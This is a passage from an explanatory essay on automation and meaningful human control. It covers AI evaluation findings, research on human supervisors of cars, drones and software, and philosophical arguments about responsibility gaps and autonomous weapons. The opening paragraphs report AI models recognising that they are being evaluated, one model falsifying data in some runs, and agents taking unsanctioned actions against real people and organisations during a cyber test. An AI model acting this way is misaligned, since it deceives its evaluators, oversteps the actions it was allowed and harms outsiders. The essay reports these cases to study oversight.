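A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest setting. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo said that low rates were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested so often.

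To address this problem in its simulated coding tasks, OpenAI excluded every case in which either model mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious lapses than Sol. But this filter removes only the cases in which a model stated its suspicion, and OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The doubt also applies to AISI's alarming result. If Astra attacked because it had correctly worked out that the targets were simulated, it might leave real ones alone.

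An AISI test that went wrong provides some direct evidence about real targets. On 28 July 2026, AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with several models that had access to the live internet. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that the institute asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", and neither model was commercially available in the form tested. Such behaviour does occur outside simulations, but a difficult hacking exercise is not typical work for an office agent.

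The best evidence on pricing programs from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used sudden changes in pricing patterns to infer which stations had adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it, as the simulations would suggest. The researchers could not see the programs, so they could not tell whether the software had learned to retaliate or merely reacted faster.

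Financial markets differ more from the simulations, because real traders use many different programs and change them often. That variety should make collusion harder, but the Bank of England has warned that firms might come to rely on similar AI models, which would reduce the variety. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that a market can produce sensible prices from naive traders' decisions as long as their errors are independent. Programs with the same training may share their errors.

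The results for AI agents carry over least to driverless cars. A taxi's software can steer, brake and request help, but it cannot invent an identity or write a program to get past a barrier. Its goal can still conflict with a limit, however. Waymo's cars moved off beside stopped school buses to clear the way, and sharper sensors alone would not have prevented that. A more relevant test for cars than any done on language models would be to run every release of a company's driving software through the same few thousand recorded lane closures and school-bus stops and publish each release's failure rate.

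In factories and homes, limits on a robot's speed and force work whether the robot is incompetent or competently does the wrong thing, because they do not depend on its language model's judgement. A written policy works only if the model follows it, but it can still help. In OpenAI's office tests, a written policy on when to ask the user first helped Sol, the less restrained model, much more than Astra. Sol's rate of unintended results fell from 18.8 to 8 percent, while Astra's fell from 3.4 to 3 percent.

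## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Requiring a machine to ask a person before it acts helps only if that person is paying attention and knows enough to answer. Those who see control failures as passing defects often rely on human supervisors to catch the ones engineers have not yet fixed, while those who want permanent human control need supervisors who can still exercise it when the machine almost never fails. Psychologists have tested people in this role since the 1940s, with mostly discouraging results.

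### The tasks that automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of the problem and is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and they now also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

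People are bad at monitoring automation because so little happens. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments, in which people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell by roughly 10 to 15 percent in the first half-hour, which shows an early decline but makes Bainbridge's claim too strong.

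Taking over from an automatic system is hard because it demands a high level of skill that the operator has had little chance to practise. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A driver may have to take over within seconds. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

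The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, writing in 2019, divided Bainbridge's problem into four difficulties.

| Limit | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The machine works faster, or uses more information, than its supervisor can follow | A trading program sends thousands of orders before anyone can diagnose the fault |
| Attention | The supervisor's mind wanders because almost nothing happens | A driver watches an empty freeway for an hour |
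| Attitude | The supervisor assumes that a reliable machine needs no checking | A driver sees an obstacle and expects the car to steer around it |
| Skill | The supervisor gets out of practice | A doctor used to software becomes worse at working without it |

An alarm can alert a supervisor whose attention has drifted, but it does little for one who doesn't understand what the machine is doing.

### Monitoring in the laboratory

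Automation complacency mostly concerns the third limit. Automation bias, a related tendency, is following a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own senses. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice does not eliminate the complacency.

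In one of the main experiments, from 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do three tasks in a flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while monitoring an automatic system that watched the engine gauges, and stepped in when it missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. Volunteers caught 82 percent of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33 percent when it was constant. They watched the system less closely when its reliability was constant, even if it was low.

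The effect disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore describe complacency as a matter of how people divide their attention between tasks. This can apply even to drivers whose only task is to watch the road, because bored drivers tend to find something else to do, such as use a phone.

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. A failure that happens once a year is far rarer than anything in these experiments, and nobody can run an experiment long enough to measure how often people would miss it.

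However, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied professional operators rather than laboratory volunteers, in realistic simulations of a nuclear plant, and did not find the expected loss of performance at higher levels of automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that researchers tend to treat variation in what people do as a liability, although few of their own safety measures would work without it. Experiments built around a planted failure show that supervisors miss a lot, but they can't count the times an operator notices something odd and quietly prevents a failure. They therefore don't measure everything that would be lost without supervisors.

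### Drivers who have to take over

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers resume control. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. They took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them by sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

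Average takeover times are a poor measure of safety because the slowest drivers are the ones who collide, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. They also note that the analysis used the mean from each study, so some individuals could have taken much longer. Suppose individual times average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.35 seconds and the long tail typical of reaction times (a lognormal distribution). One driver in 100 would then need more than 7 seconds. At 110 km/h, the average driver would travel about 80 metres before taking over, and the slow one more than 220. Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread grows with the mean, so anything that delays the average driver probably delays the slowest ones by more.

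The analysis measured how soon drivers took over, but not how well they drove afterwards. Drivers also don't always get a request to take over. At Level 2, the car may carry on towards something it hasn't detected, and the driver has to notice the problem.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this situation with Volvo cars on a Swedish test track. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis, describes the set-up in detail. Seventy-six people supervised a car that seemed to drive itself, though a driver in the back seat controlled it. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes without any trouble. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, and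 the participant had about three seconds to act.

Twenty-one of the 76 participants (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 19 to 39 percent. All participants had heard beforehand that the car might not handle objects in its lane, and 60 of them had received classroom training. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and, for the 30 who had to hold the wheel, their hands on it. Those holding the wheel reacted no sooner than the others, and some of the participants who crashed never touched the wheel.

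Of the drivers who crashed, 95 percent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues also found that only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, when drivers who had crashed had a reason to say that the car seemed trustworthy. Drivers may also be more relaxed on a test track with a professional in the back seat than on a public road. Still, the experiment separates attention from attitude unusually well, because these drivers were looking in the right direction but did not realise that they had to act.

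Crash investigations suggest that the problem also occurs on public roads. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness*, which introduces research on driver monitoring, lists drivers' over-reliance among the causes investigators found for Level 2 collisions. It also cites the case of Uber's safety driver, who was looking at her phone. The public tends to blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*.

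In later Swedish experiments with the same kind of obstacle, fewer drivers crashed when the car issued a takeover request before reaching it. This favours cars that can identify their own limits, but a car can only request a takeover for a danger that it detects.

### One person, many machines

Driverless taxis replace the driver with staff who each serve many cars. Engineers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a quantity called fan-out:

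fan-out = (time a machine runs without help ÷ time each request takes) + 1

If each request takes 30 seconds, as assumed earlier, one person could serve 121 cars that request help once an hour, but only 11 that request it every five minutes, as in a power cut. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, which would be far too few if the cars requested help every five minutes.

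The formula counts only requests from machines. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one would not normally send a request, and nobody can watch 43 video feeds well enough to catch such mistakes. The formula also assumes that the answers are right, but remote staff gave a wrong one in the school-bus case of 12 January 2026.

Experiments on people who supervise several cars are much rarer than takeover studies, and most of the older evidence concerns drones. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one and two simulated drones while searching for targets and watching for faults. Audible alerts and an autopilot both improved their performance by reducing the competition between tasks. But flying two simulated drones is very different from supervising 43 taxis, and companies have published little about how often their remote staff make mistakes.

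Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Apparently they had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, rather than losing interest. But the figures do not include mistakes that users missed, so they cannot show which group supervised better.

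### People who make the result worse

Supervisors can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

Whether people improved on the AI's accuracy depended largely on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. Apparently, people can tell when to trust the AI if they are better at the task than it is, but otherwise they tend to overrule it when it is right. This suggests that human supervision may not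 remain useful as machines overtake people. But most of these experiments measured accuracy on ordinary decisions, with time to think. A supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if that person prevents a rare disaster.

The opposite mistake is following a machine that is wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from a language model on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received correct advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output.

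Skill loss is harder to study because it takes time, but another 2025 study may have detected it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths, counting only examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the software had been in use for only a few months. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop. If the result holds up, it would support Bainbridge's worry that today's supervisors rely on skills they acquired by working manually, which later generations may never acquire.

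### When a better machine gains nothing

The rate of uncaught failures is the machine's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the supervisor misses. If a machine fails once in 1,000 operations and its supervisor catches 90 percent of the failures, there is one uncaught failure in every 10,000 operations. The rate is the same if the machine fails once in 5,000 operations and the supervisor catches 50 percent.

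| Machine fails | Supervisor catches | Failures left per million operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 100 |
| 1 in 50,000 | None | 20 |

In the second row, a fivefold improvement in the machine has not reduced the total number of missed failures, as the structural view would predict. But inattention can cancel only so much improvement. A supervisor who misses 10 percent of failures can get at most ten times worse, so the total must fall once the machine has improved more than tenfold. The threshold is higher if the supervisor starts out better. For one who catches 99 percent of failures, the machine has to improve more than a hundredfold.

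The catch rate can fall even if the supervisor is as alert as ever. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 failures are obvious and the supervisor catches them all, while the other 100 are so strange that nobody would catch them. Engineers then eliminate the obvious ones. The machine now fails a tenth as often, but the catch rate has dropped from 90 percent to zero, and the same 100 failures still get through. Engineers who repair the most visible faults first may therefore be preventing failures that supervisors already caught. A company could discover this only by recording the failures its supervisors caught as well as those they missed.

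Supervisors can also cause failures by overruling a machine that is working correctly. Suppose a machine fails 100 times per million operations and its supervisor catches half of those failures, leaving 50. If the supervisor also steps in needlessly 200 times per million operations and causes a failure half the time, that adds 100. The supervised machine then fails 150 times per million operations, compared with 100 for the machine alone.

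### The better-than-human threshold

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the control problem arises with machines that are reliable but imperfect. People stay alert when a machine is plainly unreliable. Complacency hardly matters when a machine is above a very high threshold, which the researchers call better than human, because there are almost no errors to catch. Their example is automatic gearboxes, which nobody supervises or needs to supervise. In high-stakes work, they advise against replacing a person with a machine that falls between these extremes.

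An unreliable machine may keep people alert and still not be worth using. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies of automatic warning and diagnosis aids and estimated that an aid was worse than no aid if it was right less than about 70 percent of the time.

The threshold combines two standards, near-perfect reliability and better-than-human performance. Where people perform badly, a machine can meet the second and still fail often. A gearbox is nearly perfect, but Zerilli and colleagues also mention software that predicts court rulings with 79 percent accuracy as arguably approaching the better-than-human standard, and such software is wrong about one time in five. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) say the worry about over-reliance starts when a machine's accuracy passes human experience, which is roughly where Zerilli and colleagues expect it to fade. Both can be right. Past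 that point an average supervisor may add little, so complacency does little harm, but the remaining errors still do damage and people have stopped looking for them.

Someone also has to measure whether a machine has crossed the threshold, usually the company that sells or runs it. Outsiders can check the results for frequent events such as injury crashes, where Waymo's rate on city streets is well below the human benchmark, even by the insurers' stricter method. Nobody can check rare events quickly, and even Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers.

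An average can also hide situations that the machine handles badly, as Waymo's crash rate does with closed lanes. Zerilli and colleagues allow for this by applying the threshold separately to each part of a decision. But someone has to list those parts in advance, and the cars' failures have often involved situations that nobody had listed. So the threshold seems sound for a narrow, stable function with a long record, such as a gearbox or a robot's force limit. A company taking self-driving taxis into new cities can claim to have passed the threshold only for conditions the cars have already driven in.

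### Remedies and their measured effects

Zerilli and colleagues think training cannot rid people of complacency, and prefer to divide the work so that the person always has something real to do. New Zealand's accident insurer, which handles about 2 million claims a year, designed such a system. Its software could accept simple claims but not reject any, and it passed doubtful ones to staff. No one had to watch it, because its worst mistake was to pay a claim it shouldn't have. A driverless car could similarly stop on its own but need a person's approval to pass a barrier, although a stopped car on a freeway is also a danger.

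Another way to share the work in a car is for the person to drive and the machine to supervise. *Adaptive automation* (2018) tested this with 31 people in a simulator, using an eye tracker to detect when they looked away to change a CD. When automatic steering took over during those moments, the car left its lane less often than it did with manual steering throughout. When the car steered itself normally but handed control back to distracted drivers, it did not perform significantly better than with manual driving. Software is suited to supervising because it does not get bored, but this approach requires a human driver, so it cannot help passengers in driverless taxis.

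Attention monitoring clearly changes behaviour, but its effect on safety is less certain. On the Swedish test track, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, yet more than a quarter of the drivers crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis that found that 70 percent of those who crashed had shown low visual attention during the uneventful half-hour beforehand, so a camera might identify many of the drivers at risk in advance.

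False alarms weaken the method. Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained that the car told them to hold the wheel when they already were, and sometimes switched its automation off. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 volunteers drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers who get so many unnecessary warnings may learn to stop the warnings rather than watch the road.

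Having more people supervise automation seems to help less than one would hope. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies that found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, perhaps because each person relies on the others to check. In one experiment from 2000, holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced the bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey did not consider this evidence conclusive.

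Planting failures is the most promising way to help people catch rare ones. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people better at finding rare ones afterwards. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), people who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than people who had only been warned that it could fail, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

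Bainbridge opposed artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Operators who then redo its work may have more to do than before. A company also cannot safely deliberately cause a failure in a car at freeway speed. The objection to artificial failures is weaker for remote staff, because a company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into their live requests without changing how the cars behave.

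This would also measure the share of failures that supervisors catch, a figure used in the arithmetic that companies rarely publish. If staff answered 180 of 200 planted scenes correctly, their true success rate on such scenes would probably lie between 85 and 93 percent. The estimate would be too high if staff could tell which scenes were planted, and it would cover only the kinds of failure that somebody had thought to record.

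## Arguments that human control is needed however good the machine

The principled case for human control rests on reasons that would hold even if machines made almost no mistakes. Philosophers developed many of these reasons when considering autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists three common objections to such weapons. The first is that robots cannot yet tell soldiers from civilians well enough, which better engineering might fix. The second is that letting a machine control whether a person lives or dies is wrong in itself, "no matter how technologically advanced the machine is". The third is that nobody may be responsible if the machine kills the wrong person.

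The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to Liu and Xu. It spread quickly among diplomats, although nobody had explained in detail what would make control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to do so.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, a person controls an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A severe agoraphobe who sees an injured stranger outside may recognise a strong reason to go out and help, yet be unable to. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the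 process through which people act, which gives them two conditions for human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if things were different, an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. One program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs without fail was really detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a taxi that stayed out of closed lanes only because it recognised orange cones would be tracking cones. It might have a perfect record until a patrol car closed a road without cones.

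The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may justly blame them for what it does. The condition fails if a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone means well. A taxi company could fail in the same way if its engineers knew that the cars struggled with roadworks but the manager who sent them onto freeways did not.

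| Condition | Driverless taxi | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the facts | It recognises a closed lane however the crew has closed it | It distinguishes civilians from fighters, and from civilians who have joined the fighting |
| Tracking people's reasons | It obeys traffic law even if its passenger is late | It holds fire if the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain |
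| Tracing | Whoever decides where the cars drive knows what they handle badly and accepts responsibility for sending them there | The commander knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for using it |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapons of their time would fail the tracking condition on an unpredictable battlefield. Their theory is harder to apply to taxis. A taxi should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority and some unwritten customs of the road, but the theory does not specify how reliably. It is therefore hard to say whether a car meets the condition if it handles ordinary streets better than most people but sometimes enters closed lanes.

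Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot spare civilians to gain a military advantage. The attack is a crime, but it is under meaningful human control because the weapon tracks the commander's reasons and the deaths trace back to the commander.

### Control without a hand on the wheel

Neither condition requires anyone to be present when the machine acts. Someone far away who set the right limits the day before may have much more control than someone on the spot who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The person at the button knows too little to control anything that matters.

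Writers on weapons disagree about how much human control is needed. Peter Asaro thinks that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that commanders already exercise enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to know how well the weapon complies with the laws of war where it will be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether anyone could switch it off in time, and requiring this knowledge does not ensure that commanders have it.

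Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons that act too quickly, too slowly or in too great numbers for anyone to follow. It resembles an advance care directive, which tells doctors what to do if a patient later cannot decide. Commanders would first work through the system's decisions in a simulation, which would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in an instant and speed up an underwater drone that does almost nothing for days. They would then set out what the system may do and who is accountable. Devitt leaves open whether such systems are predictable enough for this to work.

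Designers can also bring a machine under control by changing its surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road where it never meets any. On this view, Waymo increased human control over its cars when it kept them off freeways.

### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. The right-hand column gives examples from a taxi service.

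| Property | What it could mean for a driverless taxi |
|---|---|
| The system stays within a stated domain, which covers where it ought to operate as well as where it can | The company decides whether its cars should use the street beside a school at drop-off time |
| People and machine have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits | Remote staff know what the car may have missed, and the car allows for the time they need to answer |
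| Nobody has more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority | An employee who sees the road only through cameras does not take the blame for a hazard out of view |
| Investigators can link the machine's actions to decisions by people who knew they were responsible | After a car enters a closed lane, they can find out who approved the software and the route |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four as necessary but not sufficient, and each is a matter of degree. The rule about ability, authority and responsibility is the easiest to check. A company can list what a supervisor is able to do, is allowed to do and will have to answer for, and compare the lists. For example, a driver who may take the wheel at any time but is warned only in the last second has the authority to intervene but not the ability.

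They acknowledge that requiring a link to human decisions is stricter than the original tracing condition. Waymo's July filing on closed freeway lanes would probably not meet this requirement, because it joined two possible faults with "and/or". Outsiders therefore cannot tell which fault affected which car, let alone whose decision led to it.

### Whether anyone is responsible

The purpose of meaningful human control, as Veluwenkamp (2022) describes it in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, is to avoid responsibility gaps. Its importance therefore depends partly on whether such gaps exist and how bad they are. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

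1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
3. So, for some of the harm that such machines do, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias gives the example of an elevator that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The maker may be able to prove that the elevator will perform well on average, but Matthias thinks this would not settle who is responsible for a particular failure. He does not conclude that people must stay in control, since he thinks society cannot do without learning machines and will have to find new rules for them.

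Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a stronger conclusion about weapons:

1. A war is just only if it is possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths in it.
2. If an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, it is unfair to blame the designers or the commander, who did not control its choice, and it makes no sense to punish the machine.
3. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

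The requirement that someone answer for every death comes from the ethics of war. It is hard to apply to self-driving taxis, because most people accept that some road deaths are nobody's fault, such as those caused by a healthy driver's sudden heart attack.

Johannes Himmelreich denies that commanders lack control. A commander who sends out a weapon decides whether anyone faces the danger, and Himmelreich thinks this can be enough for responsibility, even though the weapon picks the target. Commanders answer for their soldiers in a similar way, although soldiers make their own choices. Schieman, who restates Sparrow's argument, also grants that people who release lethal robots are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots then do.

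Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that holding someone responsible includes assigning fault, demanding an explanation and insisting that things be put right. People can still demand explanations and corrections when fault is hard to assign.

Tigard seems right about most harm that driverless taxis do. Waymo owns its cars and must report their crashes, and regulators can demand repairs. But there may be no individual who did wrong and could have known better. A company can provide compensation and repairs, which is enough if blame exists to secure them, but it is a poor substitute for an individual if victims also deserve remorse from whoever harmed them.

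John Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator. A doctor who makes such a choice may feel guilty for years, even though wronging someone was unavoidable, and letting a machine decide could spare the doctor that guilt. The relief may be partly an illusion, because whoever wrote the machine's rule has already chosen between the patients in general terms. But it is probably easier to choose a rule for unknown patients than to turn a particular one away.

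Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply to Sparrow that no technology is free of risk, so the question is how much risk is tolerable and whether it falls on people fairly. If engineers meet a reasonable standard, such as designing a bridge to survive any flood expected in 500 years, its collapse in a worse flood is a misfortune and not a crime. Simpson and Müller think that some autonomous weapons could also meet a fair standard, and that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and make them. Matthias makes a similar allowance for a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its makers accept extra false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and society accepts the remaining risk because the benefits outweigh it.

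Holding the machine to a set standard moves responsibility to the people who set the standard and those who check that the machine meets it. This works well for common failures but less well for rare ones, such as deaths, because their rates take years to measure.

### The supervisor who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes some human supervisors as "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent and so protect the company and its technology. Her argument amounts to this:

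1. It is unfair to blame people for what they had no real chance to control.
2. After an accident, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, however little control that person had.
3. So a nominal supervisor fills a responsibility gap only by being treated unfairly.

Prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver in the Tempe crash with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The case only partly fits Elish's description, because the driver might have prevented the crash by watching the road. A supervisor who neglects a job that people can do deserves some blame. But blame is harder to defend for a lapse as common as the one on the Swedish test track, where many drivers crashed with their eyes on the road.

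Elish gives a good reason to reject human control that exists only on paper, but her argument does not show that people should keep real control. A company could meet her objection either by giving the supervisor enough time and power to intervene or by removing the supervisor and accepting the blame itself.

### Dignity and lives saved

Of all the arguments for human control, the one from dignity depends least on how often machines make mistakes:

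1. A decision to kill someone shows respect only if whoever makes it recognises the target as a human being whose life matters.
2. A machine recognises nobody in this way, however accurately it matches people to the description of a target.
3. So a machine that decides to kill wrongs its target, even if a conscientious soldier would have made the same decision.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have power over human life because they lack morality and mortality. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, examined whether autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. He judged the basis for this claim weaker than some critics had said, but strong enough to support a ban.

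One reply is that armies already kill without any such recognition. Artillery crews and people who launch cruise missiles rarely see the people they hit. If those weapons are acceptable, the lack of a personal relationship cannot by itself make autonomous weapons wrong. A defender of the dignity argument could answer that a person still chose the missile's target, or accept the comparison and condemn both kinds of weapon.

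Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, does not expect armed robots to be perfect, but thinks they could eventually kill fewer innocent people than human soldiers do. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating them. A robot feels neither fear nor a desire for revenge. It can also wait until someone fires at it, because no soldier dies if the enemy destroys it. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them.

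If he is right, requiring a human decision will lead to more civilian deaths. This is only a prediction, and a program that encodes the law can still misidentify civilians. But the principled argument for human control is supposed to hold even if the prediction comes true, so its defenders cannot just reply that the machines are not good enough.

### Ten people harmed or five

If a human decision-maker wrongly harms 10 of every 1,000 people affected and a machine would wrongly harm 5, keeping the human means 5 more victims per 1,000.

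An unfair distribution of harm could justify keeping the person in control even though the person harms more people than the machine. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people belong to a minority. The person harms 1 of them and 9 of the other 900, so everyone faces a risk of 1 percent. The machine harms 4 of the minority and 1 of the others. It halves the total harm, but it raises the minority's risk to 4 percent and cuts everyone else's to about 0.1 percent. That is a good reason to keep the person for now, but not however good the machine becomes, because engineers may be able to correct the imbalance.

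The person's mistakes may also be easier to reverse. If the person can explain each decision and appeals overturn 7 of the 10 mistakes, 3 people suffer lasting harm. All 5 of the machine's mistakes may stand if nobody can explain its decisions. A better machine could remove this difference too, by giving reasons that people can check.

Once the machine has no such defects, the remaining argument for human control is that a human decision is valuable in itself. Some people might accept an additional risk of half a percentage point to have one, such as a patient who prefers a human surgeon. Imposing that risk on others is much harder to justify. A pedestrian cannot choose who or what is driving the approaching car. If the law requires a human driver because voters value human control, some of the added risk falls on pedestrians who never agreed to it. The safer machine would also allow better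 compensation. If it reduced the number of victims from 10 to 5, the same fund could pay each of them twice as much.

Often there is no need to choose between fewer victims and clear responsibility. A machine can make the individual decisions and still be under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant reasons and someone who understands it answers for its use. There are then 5 victims rather than 10, and they can still hold someone responsible. Only the dignity argument requires a person to make each decision.

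Someone who defends human control on grounds of dignity can treat dignity as one consideration among several. It might then outweigh a small safety advantage for the machine, such as 9.9 victims rather than 10, but not a large one. On this view, the case for human control weakens as machines improve. Someone who thinks nothing can outweigh dignity would have to keep a human in control even if the machine harmed nobody.

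### When more control is worse

All these arguments treat human control as good. The philosopher Sven Nyholm points out that complete control can be dangerous or even wrong. A car that obeyed every spoken order would stop in the middle of a freeway if a passenger told it to. The moral value of control also depends on who controls what. People admire self-control for its own sake, but condemn one adult's complete control over another even if it causes no further harm.

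Nyholm suggests that some machines are extensions of the people or organisations that use them. On this view, a company that keeps such machines under control exercises a kind of self-control, and losing that control is a failing even if nobody gets hurt. This supports the principled claim, because it gives human control a value that does not depend on preventing accidents.

Nyholm doubts that robots that look and behave like people will ever have minds like ours, but thinks that complete control over them could symbolise the domination of a person, so engineers should avoid the human form unless they have a strong reason to use it. This worry applies less to taxis, trading programs and factory arms than to humanoid robots. It is also weaker for considerable but incomplete control. Few people object to the considerable control that teachers and employers have over others within limits.

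### Which decisions are ethically sensitive

The principled claim applies only to ethically sensitive decisions, so its defenders need to say which decisions those are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to protect human control wherever basic rights are at stake, including life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy. Because a car can kill people, this standard covers nearly everything it does.

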